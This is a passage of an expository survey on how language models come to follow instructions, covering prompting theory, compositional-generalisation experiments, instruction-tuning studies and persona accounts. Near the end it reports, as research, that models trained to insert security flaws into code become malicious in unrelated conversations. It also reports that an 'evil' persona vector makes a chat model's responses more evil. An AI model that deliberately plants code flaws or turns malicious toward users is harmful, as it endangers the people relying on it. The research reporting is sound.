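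This result resembles Hahn and Goyal's theorem on intermediate steps, but assumes a separate call to the model for each step. If the model writes all the steps in one long response, its input at each step also includes the rest of the prompt, which may make its predictions better or worse. The bound then needs another term for any harm this does.

Splitting the limerick request into separate calls could help keep the sender's name out of the poem. The first call could summarise the letter, the second could replace the name with "a tenant", and the third could turn the result into a limerick. The third prompt would not contain the name, so the model would be unlikely to mention it. In a single response, the signed letter would still be in the prompt. But to use separate calls, the user would have to devise the plan and supply worked examples of each step, and the theory covers only steps with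 one correct output, whereas a letter can be turned into many acceptable limericks. Tong and colleagues also leave open how a model might find such a plan by itself, as it would have to when given only an instruction.

Their experiment on plans used Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta that could already add numbers of up to five digits. They trained it on 20,000 six-digit additions and then tested it on seven-digit ones with two plans. One plan used six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by 10 and a final step that combined the results. For example, to add 4,512,347 and 2,130,586, the model can compute 451,234 + 213,058 = 664,292 and 7 + 6 = 13, multiply the first sum by 10 to get 6,642,920, and add 13 to get 6,642,933. The other plan's steps included seven-digit additions.

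With the first plan, the probability that the model assigned to the correct output varied less from step to step. The second plan did worse than asking for the answer directly, which is unsurprising because it required the model to do what it already couldn't do. The researchers had also given the model 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan and none for the seven-digit steps in the second. The comparison shows that a bad plan can hurt, but it gives little evidence about whether pretraining alone provides the right steps.

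### Small differences between prompts and training text

Jiao and colleagues instead consider prompts that differ only slightly from pretraining text. Their evidence-shift assumption is that, given the same task and preceding text, the next-token distributions in prompts and in pretraining differ by at most $s$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any set of tokens. The assumption allows for modest changes in style, but it doesn't help with wording that never appears in the training text for that task. If a group of users always writes "revert" where the training text for the same task never does, $s$ must be 1, its largest possible value.

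The assumption extends their bound for prompts that spell out intermediate steps. Among other terms, the new bound contains

$$3m\mathcal{M}(s+\Delta_{\text{prior}}),$$

where $m$ is the number of demonstrations. The difference between priors, $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$, and the multiplier $\mathcal{M}$ come from the original bound, and $\mathcal{M}$ was at least $10^{50}$ in the earlier example of a 50-token prompt. Even with a single demonstration, $s$ would then have to be less than about $3\times10^{-51}$ to keep this term below 1. No real change in style is that small.

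More demonstrations make this term larger, because they increase $m$ and also increase $\mathcal{M}$ by making the prompt less probable. In Tong and colleagues' theory, however, more demonstrations help the user. The two results are compatible because an upper bound can be far above the true error, but this bound gives no useful guarantee for prompts that differ noticeably from the training text.

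### A bound that needs no demonstrations

*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) analyses prompts without worked examples, but for models that classify images. Pretraining on captioned images teaches these models how images relate to captions. The user then links captions to classes by writing a caption for each class, such as "photo of a cat", and the model assigns a new image to the class whose caption matches it best.

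Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ its class and $Z$ a caption. Theorem 1 compares this indirect route with an ideal predictor that knows how images relate to classes. The mean squared difference between them is at most a constant times

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I(X;Y\mid Z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(g_{\text{prompt}}(Z)-g_{\text{true}}(Z))^2\big].$$

The first term, residual dependence, measures how much the image reveals about the class beyond what the caption reveals. If captions never mention a bird's beak and two species differ only in their beaks, no prompt can make up for the missing information. The second term, prompt bias, compares what a caption implies about the class according to the user's prompts ($g_{\text{prompt}}$) with what it actually implies ($g_{\text{true}}$). Better training can't remove either term.

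The theorem assumes that a given image has the same kinds of captions in pretraining and in the test. One of the paper's two estimation methods adds a penalty for prompts whose captions are rare in pretraining. For example, if half the prompts use a caption with a pretraining probability of one in a million, the penalty is about 250,000, far too large for the bound to be informative. This method also doesn't cover prompts with captions that could not occur in pretraining.

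Mehta and Harchaoui tested their theory on simulated data and on images, not on language models. In the simulation, reducing the residual dependence brought the indirect route close to the ideal predictor. With images, they compared 18 standard templates with real captions of images from each class. Real captions did better once there were about ten per class, and accuracy kept rising up to about 100 captions per class. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points. Descriptions written by a language model helped greatly with textures, but for flowers a single template, "a photo of a __, a type of flower", often did better. A prompt can therefore work well without being varied or elaborate, provided it links the caption to the right class.

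According to the paper, its result applies to instructions only by analogy, because prompting means something different for language models. In the paper's terms, "please revert" has a high prompt bias, because the user means "reply" but the phrase means "undo" in the training text. A model that learned its training text perfectly would still misread the phrase. Without demonstrations, the user's best remedy is to write "reply" instead.

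## Whether trained models combine skills never seen together

Replacing "revert" with "reply" fixes a wording problem, but rewording doesn't help when a request combines familiar parts in a new way. The compositional theories don't establish whether real networks learn to handle such requests, and the earlier experiments gave mixed results. A transformer trained on GINC failed on tasks missing from its training text, but in Skill-Mix, GPT-4 combined sets of six skills that had probably never occurred together in its training data.

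### Swapping fragments that behave alike

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) study a deliberately limited kind of learning that they call pattern matching. All such a learner can do is replace one fragment of an input with another that behaved the same way in training.

Consider questions that take two lookups. The first finds a person from a name and a relation, and the second finds a fact about that person. The learner sees only the inputs and the final answers:

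| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ann, mother, birthplace | Lima |
| Ben, boss, birthplace | Lima |
| Ann, mother, profession | dentist |
| Ben, boss, profession | ? |

Ann's mother and Ben's boss are the same woman, Carla, but her name never appears in the training data. The learner's only evidence of the link is that "Ann, mother" and "Ben, boss" lead to the same answer when "birthplace" follows. If it treats the two fragments as interchangeable and has seen that Ann's mother is a dentist, it can infer that Ben's boss is a dentist, even though it has never seen a question about the boss's job.

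Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally $k$-equivalent in a dataset if they meet two conditions:

- The dataset contains both fragments, in the same positions, in at least $k$ shared contexts.
- The two fragments give the same answer in every context that they share.

The $k$-coverage of the dataset is the set of inputs that a chain of such swaps connects to some training input. It depends only on the data, so researchers can calculate it before training a network. A pattern-matching learner has no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

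The number $k$ matters because fragments can agree by accident. For example, Ben's boss and Ann's mother might be different people who come from the same city. Suppose there are 50 tokens and both lookup tables are random. About 1 in 50 of the other fragments leads to the same person as "Ann, mother". Of the fragments that lead to someone else, about 1 in 50 still gives the same answer in any one context. About half of all matches are therefore coincidences if each pair of fragments shares one context, compared with only about 2% if each pair shares two.

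### How much data recombination takes

Chang and colleagues also filled both tables at random in their experiments, so that a network could not exploit any other regularity. With 50 tokens, each table has 2,500 entries, and the training examples used 70% of the entries in each. Those entries allow about 61,000 different questions. The researchers trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on some of these questions and tested them on others.

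A training set of 5,000 questions brought every test question into the 1-coverage, but the transformers needed stronger evidence than that. With 10,000 questions, they learned test questions supported by many shared contexts much sooner than those supported by few, and some of the latter lagged even after very long training. Accuracy on the test questions jumped to nearly 100% at around 20,000 training questions, about a third of all possible questions.

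On questions that needed a table entry missing from training, the networks did no better than guessing, with an accuracy of 1 in 50. This was inevitable, because the entries were random and the rest of the data couldn't determine them. The networks also failed on many questions inside the coverage, which is more informative because the training data did contain some evidence for those answers.

Chang and colleagues also prove how the data requirement grows. For a two-step lookup with $n$ tokens, a learner that needs $k$ shared contexts can answer all the new combinations if the number of training examples is at least about

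$$N\approx n^{c},\qquad c=2.5-\frac{0.5}{k},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. For $k=2$ the exponent is 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26. The number of possible questions grows faster, as $n^3$. If the measured trend continued from 50 tokens to 500, the data requirement would grow about 180-fold and the number of questions 1,000-fold, so the necessary share would fall from a third to about 6%.

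For three lookups in a row, the measured exponent was 2.58. Increasing the transformers from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters left the exponents unchanged, so larger networks did not learn to recombine from proportionally less data. Writing out the intermediate results, which also helped in Chiang and Yogatama's arithmetic experiment, lowered the exponent for three lookups to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five lookups then had nearly the same exponent.

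If GPT-4 could only swap fragments in this strict sense, its results on Skill-Mix would be hard to explain, because its training text probably contained so few of the combinations. Chang and colleagues suggest two other ways to generalise. A network might learn a general property of an operation, such as that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition, or it might reuse one operation at different steps. The experiments rule out the first by using random tables and the second by using a different table for each step, but ordinary language offers many opportunities for both. The experiments therefore show what pattern matching alone can achieve, and a model trained on real text may need far less data.

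### When one input matters in two ways

Swapping fragments becomes much harder when part of the input affects the answer in more than one way. Suppose the third item in the question is "form of address". Ann calls Carla, her mother, "Mum", while Ben calls Carla, his boss, "Dr Ruiz". The relation now both helps to identify Carla and determines what to call her, so "Ann, mother" and "Ben, boss" are no longer interchangeable, even though both identify Carla. The learner can still swap "Ann, mother" with "Dan, mother" if Ann and Dan are siblings, but it has to collect evidence for each relation separately.

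Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version with random tables, transformers given standard training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations failed to master the rest. Scaling up to 1.5 billion parameters didn't help significantly. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal activity suggests that it never formed a single representation of the intermediate result. Activity for fragments with the same intermediate result had clustered together in the ordinary two-step task, but here it did so only when the fragments also shared the second input. Writing out the intermediate result improved accuracy but didn't solve the problem.

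The limerick request has a similar structure. The letter affects the poem through its summary and through the sender's name, which the poem must leave out. Two letters with the same summary but different senders are therefore not interchangeable. This is only an analogy, since the theory deals with inputs of fixed length and a single correct token. The networks in these experiments also received no instructions or demonstrations, and each learned one fixed task from its training examples.

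### Learning a few tasks and generalising to thousands

Abedsoltan and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, reach a more encouraging result for models that learn many related tasks from demonstrations. In their setting, a task consists of $T$ steps, and each step uses one of $D$ operations, so there are $D^T$ possible tasks. They prove that a suitable learner can generalise to all of them after training on about

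$$D\ln(100\,DT)$$

randomly chosen tasks. With ten operations and five steps, that means 86 training tasks for a family of 100,000.

The number is so small because the learner needs to see each operation at each step, not every combination of operations. The probability that a particular operation never appears at a particular step in $m$ random tasks is $(1-1/D)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m/D}$. There are $DT$ pairs of an operation and a step, so with $m=D\ln(100DT)$, the probability that any pair is missing is at most 1%.

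The theorem depends on dividing each task into the right steps. The learner must be able to tell from the demonstrations which operation each step uses, so the experiments needed demonstrations with the intermediate results written out. In one experiment, transformers trained on 122 parity problems generalised to about 6,400 others. In each problem, the model has to find out which few positions in a string of bits matter and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The GINC transformer, which failed on new tasks, had trained on only five tasks.

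In a further test, two of the relevant positions never occurred in the same training task, and accuracy on tasks that combined them was still 96.2%. In another, the researchers removed one position from a particular step but kept it at the others, and accuracy on tasks that used it at that step was 45.6%, no better than guessing. The networks could combine operations in new ways, but only if each operation stayed at a step where they had seen it. A language model with the same weakness might fail to obey "without naming the sender" at the end of a request if it had only seen the phrase at the beginning. Large models may seldom face this problem, because web text is so varied that common phrases probably appear in almost every position.

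Experiments on new combinations can also overstate what a network has learned. Reversing a word and then putting it in capitals gives the same result as doing these steps in the opposite order, so a test on the "unseen" order may repeat a task from training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines such equivalences and how well the training data cover the individual operations. It concludes that many earlier successes of models that answer without intermediate steps may be artefacts of benchmark design.

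### Training on parts and training on combinations

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied recombination during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. They used 24 functions that transform strings of letters. Each prompt gives a starting string and a nested combination of functions, such as $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$. They first fine-tuned a model on correct written-out solutions and then rewarded it for correct final answers. The table shows accuracy on combinations of three functions. In the last two rows, the fine-tuning data left out four of the functions, while the reinforcement learning used all of them.

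| Training | Combinations seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all functions | 83% | 22% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning without four functions | 84% | 15% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 96% | 36% |

The first row is the most relevant to pretraining, because this kind of fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the next token. The model learned to solve familiar combinations well but failed on most new ones. A low loss on familiar combinations evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar ones, although the text in this experiment was far more uniform than the web.

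Starting from the same fine-tuned model, the researchers then compared equally long reinforcement learning on single functions and on combinations of three, testing each resulting model on new combinations of four. Accuracy rose from 4.8% to 14.8% with single functions and to 42.6% with combinations. The comparison somewhat favours the second model, because solving three steps is closer to solving four than solving one is. In another experiment, though, Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data. Putting them back on their own did little for performance on longer combinations that used them, but putting them back inside combinations recovered most of the lost performance.

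Their theory explains this with a condition similar to coverage. A model can solve a new combination if its training included an example of each local connection between parts, even if it never included the whole combination. Training on single functions doesn't provide examples of those connections.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) partly agrees. It tested models on combining facts from memory with facts from the prompt. Models that had first learned the two skills separately almost doubled their accuracy after reinforcement learning on combined problems, while models that had learned only one of the skills generalised poorly. Models first trained on combined problems gained very little from the same reinforcement learning, though they started it at a similar accuracy. Kong and colleagues found instead that combinations worked better than single functions in the first stage.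 The tasks differ too much to settle the disagreement, but in both studies the successful models practised combinations at some point.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used data-structure tasks to compare training on single operations with training on combinations of them. A single-operation task might be to insert a number into a list, and a combined task might be to insert a number, delete another and insert a third. They trained separate copies of a model on the two kinds of task, with 5 to 10 items or operations, and tested them with up to 30.

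Training on single operations improved those operations but transferred poorly to combined tasks, especially ones that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on combined tasks improved both. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. All the models were nearly perfect at the single operations in these tasks, but the model trained only on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on whole tasks as they got longer.

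He and colleagues trace the difference to accumulating errors and unfamiliar situations. They prove that the probability of failing a task with $T$ operations is at most

$$C_T\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations in practice and $C_T$ measures how rare the situations in the long task were in practice. Even in the best case, $C_T$ equals $T$. An error rate of 1% then allows a failure rate of up to 30% on a task with 30 operations. If some of those situations are ten times rarer in practice than in the long task, the limit rises to 300% and guarantees nothing.

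Combined practice made the models better at combining operations, but it did not teach them operations that the training had not included, so it helped much less when a new task required one. In one test, the models had to arrange data in several dimensions after practising with simpler data. In another, they had to extract a familiar problem from a story about clinic appointments. Accuracy improved only modestly in both cases.

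In both studies the prompt states which operations to perform, so the results are about following instructions, though of a very narrow kind. Neither study isolates the effect of pretraining, because He and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and Kong and colleagues varied only the data for the later training stages. The low accuracy after training on single operations therefore doesn't show what a base model could have learned from web text.

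*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) comes closer, because its experiments vary the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning did not teach models pretrained only on two separate operations to perform one after the other. When 2.5% of the pretraining examples contained the combination, the models got 75% of such problems exactly right.

That seems to conflict with Hahn and Goyal's small models, which in most tests could combine two functions that had never appeared in the same program. But those models had seen many other functions combined, and the fine-tuned models of Zhao and colleagues had also seen some skills combined before they combined others. The experiments suggest that networks have to learn how to combine skills from examples of combination, though not necessarily examples of the combination they later need. Web text contains an enormous variety of such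 examples, so a base model is much better prepared to combine skills than a network that has only been trained on them one at a time.

### Looking for a shared mechanism inside models

A model that learns a general ability to combine skills may have one internal mechanism that tracks whether its response satisfies the request. It might instead rely on separate skills, such as one for counting words and another for recognising a formal style. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for signs of a shared mechanism in three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their nine tasks included writing a sentence with a given number of words, leaving out a given word, producing valid JSON (a structured data format) and writing a positive or negative review. The prompts contained no worked examples.

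They paired each prompt with ready-made responses, half of which satisfied the instruction. They then trained probes, the simple classifiers that Hahn and Goyal also used, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a response satisfied the instruction. They trained each specialist probe on one task and a general probe on all nine.

| Model | Average of the nine specialist probes | Weakest specialist (topic) | General probe |
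|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 2B IT | 75% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 71% | 60% | 63% |

Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that the models coordinate many skills instead of using a universal mechanism. The general probe was 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the average specialist, but it was more accurate than the topic specialist in all three models, so their statement that it consistently underperforms is too strong. Small differences are also hard to interpret because the figures average over all layers and positions in the text, including positions where every probe's accuracy was close to chance.

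Tests across tasks support their conclusion better. Probes for one task usually worked poorly on others, except among some tasks that may draw on similar information. In Llama, for example, the topic probe was 78% to 87% accurate at judging sentiment and whether a response left out a forbidden word. Information about counting words, characters and formatting was available in the early layers, while information about topic, sentiment and style became clear only in later ones. A single mechanism that worked the same way for every instruction would probably not produce this pattern.

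Rocchetti and Ferrara's finding about timing is much weaker. The probes were close to 50% accurate before the response began and reached 85% to 95% during it. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models check their work as they write and do not plan ahead. But the responses came from a fixed collection, and the failures were correct responses to a different version of the prompt. A 20-word sentence, for example, served as the failure for a prompt that asked for five words. Before the response starts, a model has read only the prompt, which doesn't indicate whether the researchers will supply a good response or a bad one. The probes could hardly have done better than guessing at that point, whether or not the models plan.

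More generally, a successful probe shows that a model's activity contains some information, but the model may not use it. When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Rocchetti and Ferrara also tried removing the information that one probe relied on and measuring how much worse another probe performed. This shows which probes depend on the same information. They would have had to let the model continue writing with the altered activity to find out whether the model itself depends on it.

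Other evidence suggests that models do share some components between prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose activity represents the task. How strongly a prompt activates these heads helps explain why one wording works better than another. Some failures occur because representations of other tasks compete with the right one, much as the latent-task view predicts. Models could still have separate skills for carrying out each task, using shared components to recognise what the user wants and different ones to do it.

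None of Rocchetti and Ferrara's nine tasks requires a model to follow two instructions at once, so their experiments don't test how models combine skills. They propose to study requests such as one for a formal email of under 50 words that avoids the word "meeting", which would be much closer to the limerick request.

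## Whether instruction tuning reveals the ability or creates it

GPT-4 could combine six skills on request, but OpenAI had trained it further after pretraining. That training may have brought out an ability the base model already had, or it may have created that ability.

Early results supported both ideas. In 2021, two projects called FLAN and T0 rewrote existing language datasets as instructions with answers and fine-tuned models on them. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), this tuning led to strong zero-shot results on unseen tasks, sometimes better than those of larger models without it. Models seemed to learn to follow instructions by practising many different ones. In 2023, the LIMA project turned a base model into a good assistant with only about 1,000 examples. Its researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all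 its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users.

The second view's formula makes the disagreement more precise. It weights each latent task's prediction $p(y\mid x,t)$ by the task's posterior $p(t\mid x)$. If tuning only reveals an ability, it changes the weights $p(t\mid x)$, so answering a request becomes more probable than adding another request to a list. If tuning creates an ability, it changes $p(y\mid x,t)$, what the model writes once it is doing the right task. A real network doesn't store these factors separately, so experiments can test the distinction only indirectly.

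### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues deleted the instructions from LIMA's 1,030 examples and fine-tuned two base models on the responses alone. They also tried several stranger methods. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's responses to those of the same base model tuned on the complete examples.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 2.4% | 4.7% |
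| LIMA responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

Models tuned only on responses followed instructions nearly as well as models tuned on instructions paired with responses. Their tuning data didn't show which response belonged to which instruction, so they had probably learned to match the two in pretraining.

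Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that the model might have inferred what to do from the words "user" and "assistant", which still marked the training text. With the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead, Llama's win rate was 41.8%. The second was that the model might have learned from the roughly one-tenth of responses that began by rephrasing the missing instruction. After GPT-4 rewrote those openings, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) used the same method and also concluded that base models can already process instructions.

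The team included OLMo because Llama's developers might have deliberately added instruction data to its pretraining text. OLMo's developers had not, and the results were similar. OLMo's web text presumably still contained ordinary questions with answers, but that is compatible with the claim that models learn to follow instructions from such text.

The win rates compare two versions of a small model, so 43% isn't the share of instructions the models followed. One version had seen only 1,030 examples. The result therefore shows that LIMA's instructions added little to its responses, but a larger and more varied set of instructions might add more.

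### Why a base model can know the answer and not give it

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models could already match responses to instructions. They paired each instruction with its own response and with the response to another instruction chosen at random. Llama gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after tuning on LIMA. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning therefore didn't improve this ability in either model.

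This is compatible with the base models' poor behaviour. Suppose that after the tiramisu request a model gives another request a probability of 90%, a recipe 10% and tax advice one in a million. It ranks the recipe far above the tax advice but usually continues with another request. If tuning makes every kind of response 100 times more probable relative to further requests, the probability of a recipe rises to about 92%, and tax advice remains very rare. The cue "Answer:" had a similar effect in the earlier example, but only for one prompt.

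The ranking test is easy, though. A model can prefer a recipe to tax advice simply because the recipe shares a topic with the request. The limerick request requires distinguishing a poem that names the sender from one that doesn't, and the test compares no such pairs. The test may also underestimate the models, because a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, so a short irrelevant response can rank above a long correct one.

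### Tuning on one task

The table shows that tuning a model on a single kind of response partly produces a general assistant. We would not expect this if tuning taught the model what good responses look like in general. Models tuned only on poems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. Models tuned on mathematics problems did the same, but often ended their answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how that dataset marks a final result. They followed the dataset's style closely only when the new instruction resembled a mathematics problem.

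Chess was the exception. After the researchers trained the models to produce a game's moves from the two players' ratings, the models responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because chess games begin in so few ways, but the inputs may matter too. In the other four datasets, the input is an English request, a question or a title that indicates what the output should be, whereas a pair of chess ratings contains no request. Tuning a model on English requests for chess games would help separate these explanations.

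### Three rules instead of training

Even without further training, a small change to a base model's predictions can make it respond to instructions. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that a base model would choose 77.7% of the tokens in a good response by itself. The other 22.3% may still be hard to find. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it takes skill to know which moves to change.

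To test how simple the change could be, they wrote rules that give each possible next token $w$ a score $r(w,x)$ and multiplied the base model's probabilities accordingly:

$$q_{\text{new}}(w\mid x)\;\propto\;q(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}.$$

The rules are short:

- The score for ending the response rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. After 100 tokens it is 6, which makes ending about 400 times more probable relative to other tokens.
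- Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. The word "I", for instance, gets −5 and becomes about 150 times less probable, because the base model often used it to begin a refusal.
- Every token that has already occurred gets −1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times less probable.

With these rules, Llama won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one of them lowered the figure to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

In the published code, the rules take some account of what the user asked. The third rule penalises words from the instruction as well as the response, although the paper mentions only words from the response. Penalising the instruction's words makes the model less likely to respond to the tiramisu request with a similar request for cake.

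The answers were often mediocre, and only one of the three the paper prints is really good. Hewitt and colleagues say that tuning on a single task probably doesn't teach models these particular rules. The experiment shows that a simple change is enough for some instruction following, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning consists of such a change.

### Learning instructions from nothing

The strongest-sounding evidence that models need to learn from many instructions comes from *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2025). The paper reduces following an instruction to replacing one string of letters with another. For example, the instruction "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because only the first match changes, and leaves "canada" as it is. Repeatedly applying an ordered list of such rules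 gives a Markov algorithm, which can carry out any computation, but the models in the experiment had to apply only one rule once.

Every training set had one million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, even with thousands of examples per rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded, even with very few examples of each. When some inputs contained nothing to replace, about 400 rules were enough.

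With 10,000 rules, models stayed accurate on new rules even if a few rules dominated the training set, but with 1,000 rules, a very uneven mixture left too many of them barely represented. Models trained only on highly regular strings, such as those with long runs of the same letter, did poorly on less regular strings. Mixing several kinds of regular string helped, but only with enough different rules.

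These models had no pretraining on language. *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes them as small six-layer transformers that started from random parameters. The experiment therefore shows how much variety a network needs to learn this kind of task from scratch, but not what tuning adds to a base model. It doesn't contradict Hewitt and colleagues' success with 571 poems, each paired with the request "Write a poem called" and a title. Their base models had already been trained on a large part of the web, which contains far more than 1,000 kinds of request. If that text supplies the variety, the two groups' results are consistent.

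### More variety in the tuning data

Zhang and colleagues also tuned pretrained models, which bears more directly on the dispute. In one experiment, Mistral-7B learned to apply algebraic rules such as $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$ inside longer expressions. With the number of training examples fixed at 50,000, increasing the number of rules from 10 to 40 raised accuracy on unseen rules from 44% to 80% for simpler expressions and from 33% to 58% for more complex ones. The pretrained model had some success on new rules after training on only ten, whereas the string-replacement models needed hundreds. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but this is what one would expect if part of the ability came from pretraining.

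Variety also helped in a more realistic test. The researchers tuned Mistral-7B on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and replaced some of them with examples from OpenOrca, a broad collection built from FLAN's tasks. They measured instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark whose requests include conditions a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Tuning examples | Instruction following | Average of all tests |
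|---|---|---|
| 20,000 reasoning problems | 25.3 | 39.1 |
| 80,000 reasoning problems | 24.7 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 from OpenOrca | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| 30,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 from OpenOrca | 46.6 | 47.6 |

Quadrupling the number of reasoning problems did not improve instruction following, but replacing half of them with general instructions from OpenOrca improved it a great deal. The improvement may come from OpenOrca's greater variety, or simply from its tasks being closer to those in the test.

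General instructions can improve even a programming model's results on coding tests. The base model DeepSeek-Coder averaged 64.2 on these tests after tuning on 20,000 coding examples. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1, higher than the 66.4 it reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5.

Different tests may explain why the results for Mistral seem to conflict with those of Hewitt and colleagues, whose models became fairly good general assistants after tuning on mathematics alone. A judge model can pick a sensible answer that ignores a word limit, but the same answer gets no credit on IFEval. Narrow tuning may be enough to get a model to answer a request but not to follow every condition in it. Given the limerick request, such a model might write a decent poem about the letter but put the sender's name in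 the first line.

### The latent variable as a writer

Such different kinds of tuning may all work because they change what the model infers about the writer of the text. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model must infer what a document's writer believes and wants in order to predict the document, even though the training data contain only the text. Under this explanation, the latent variable in the formula stands for a kind of writer instead of a task.

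Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles, each made up of ten statements by a single writer, without identifying the writers. A simple classifier could identify the type of writer with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity partway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs. The network could therefore imitate one consistent writer even though the encyclopedia as a whole was inconsistent.

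A prompt can have a similar effect on a large model. Andreas cites tests that used questions people on the internet often get wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose, but only to 58%. When the prompt included examples of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. The prompts contained no information about the test questions, so they must have changed which of its possible answers the model gave.

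In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop this idea for chatbots. They propose that a base model can simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. They use this to explain why models trained to insert security flaws into code can become malicious in unrelated conversations, but don't if the user in the training examples asks for the flaws. Inserting flaws suggests bad intentions only when the user hasn't asked for them.

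The same reasoning would account for most of the table from Hewitt and colleagues. A thousand helpful responses suggest a helpful writer even without the questions. Poems that match their titles suggest someone who writes what others ask for, and who would therefore answer a request for a recipe with a recipe. A list of chess moves suggests only someone who records games. Neither group tested this explanation, and it would have been easy to invent a different one if training on chess had worked.

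Training a model on descriptions of a character can also change how it plays that character. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model already knew German from pretraining, so it only had to learn when to use it.

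There is some evidence that these characters exist inside a model before tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model's internal activity when it wrote, for example, as an evil character and as a harmless one. The study extracted such a difference after only 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, before the model had reached the instruction data in mid-training. Adding this difference to the activity of the finished chat model made its responses more evil. Differences for sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters carried over too, although humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. But the study didn't test a character who answers requests, and a difference that can change a model's behaviour isn't necessarily the one that tuning uses.

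Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They note that tuned models also have some internal features that base models lack, and that researchers may find the features inherited from base models more easily because those features are easier to interpret.

The account explains why a tuned model tries to answer, but it does less to explain whether the model can. If the network has never learned to write about people without naming them, choosing a different character won't give it that skill.

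### Measuring how much tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a way to measure what a base model lacks. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model's parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches this level with the model's help:

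$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, and the shortest one they found sets an upper limit.

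For school mathematics, a program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the accuracy of the pretrained OLMo 3 32B to 72.2%, while no pretrained model scored above 29.6% without a program. For instruction following, the pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a much larger program, about 3 megabytes (25 million bits), to reach its best IFEval score. That is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but far more than the hundred bytes needed to write an instruction to answer the user and obey every condition. Either tuning teaches more than a format, or the researchers missed much shorter programs.

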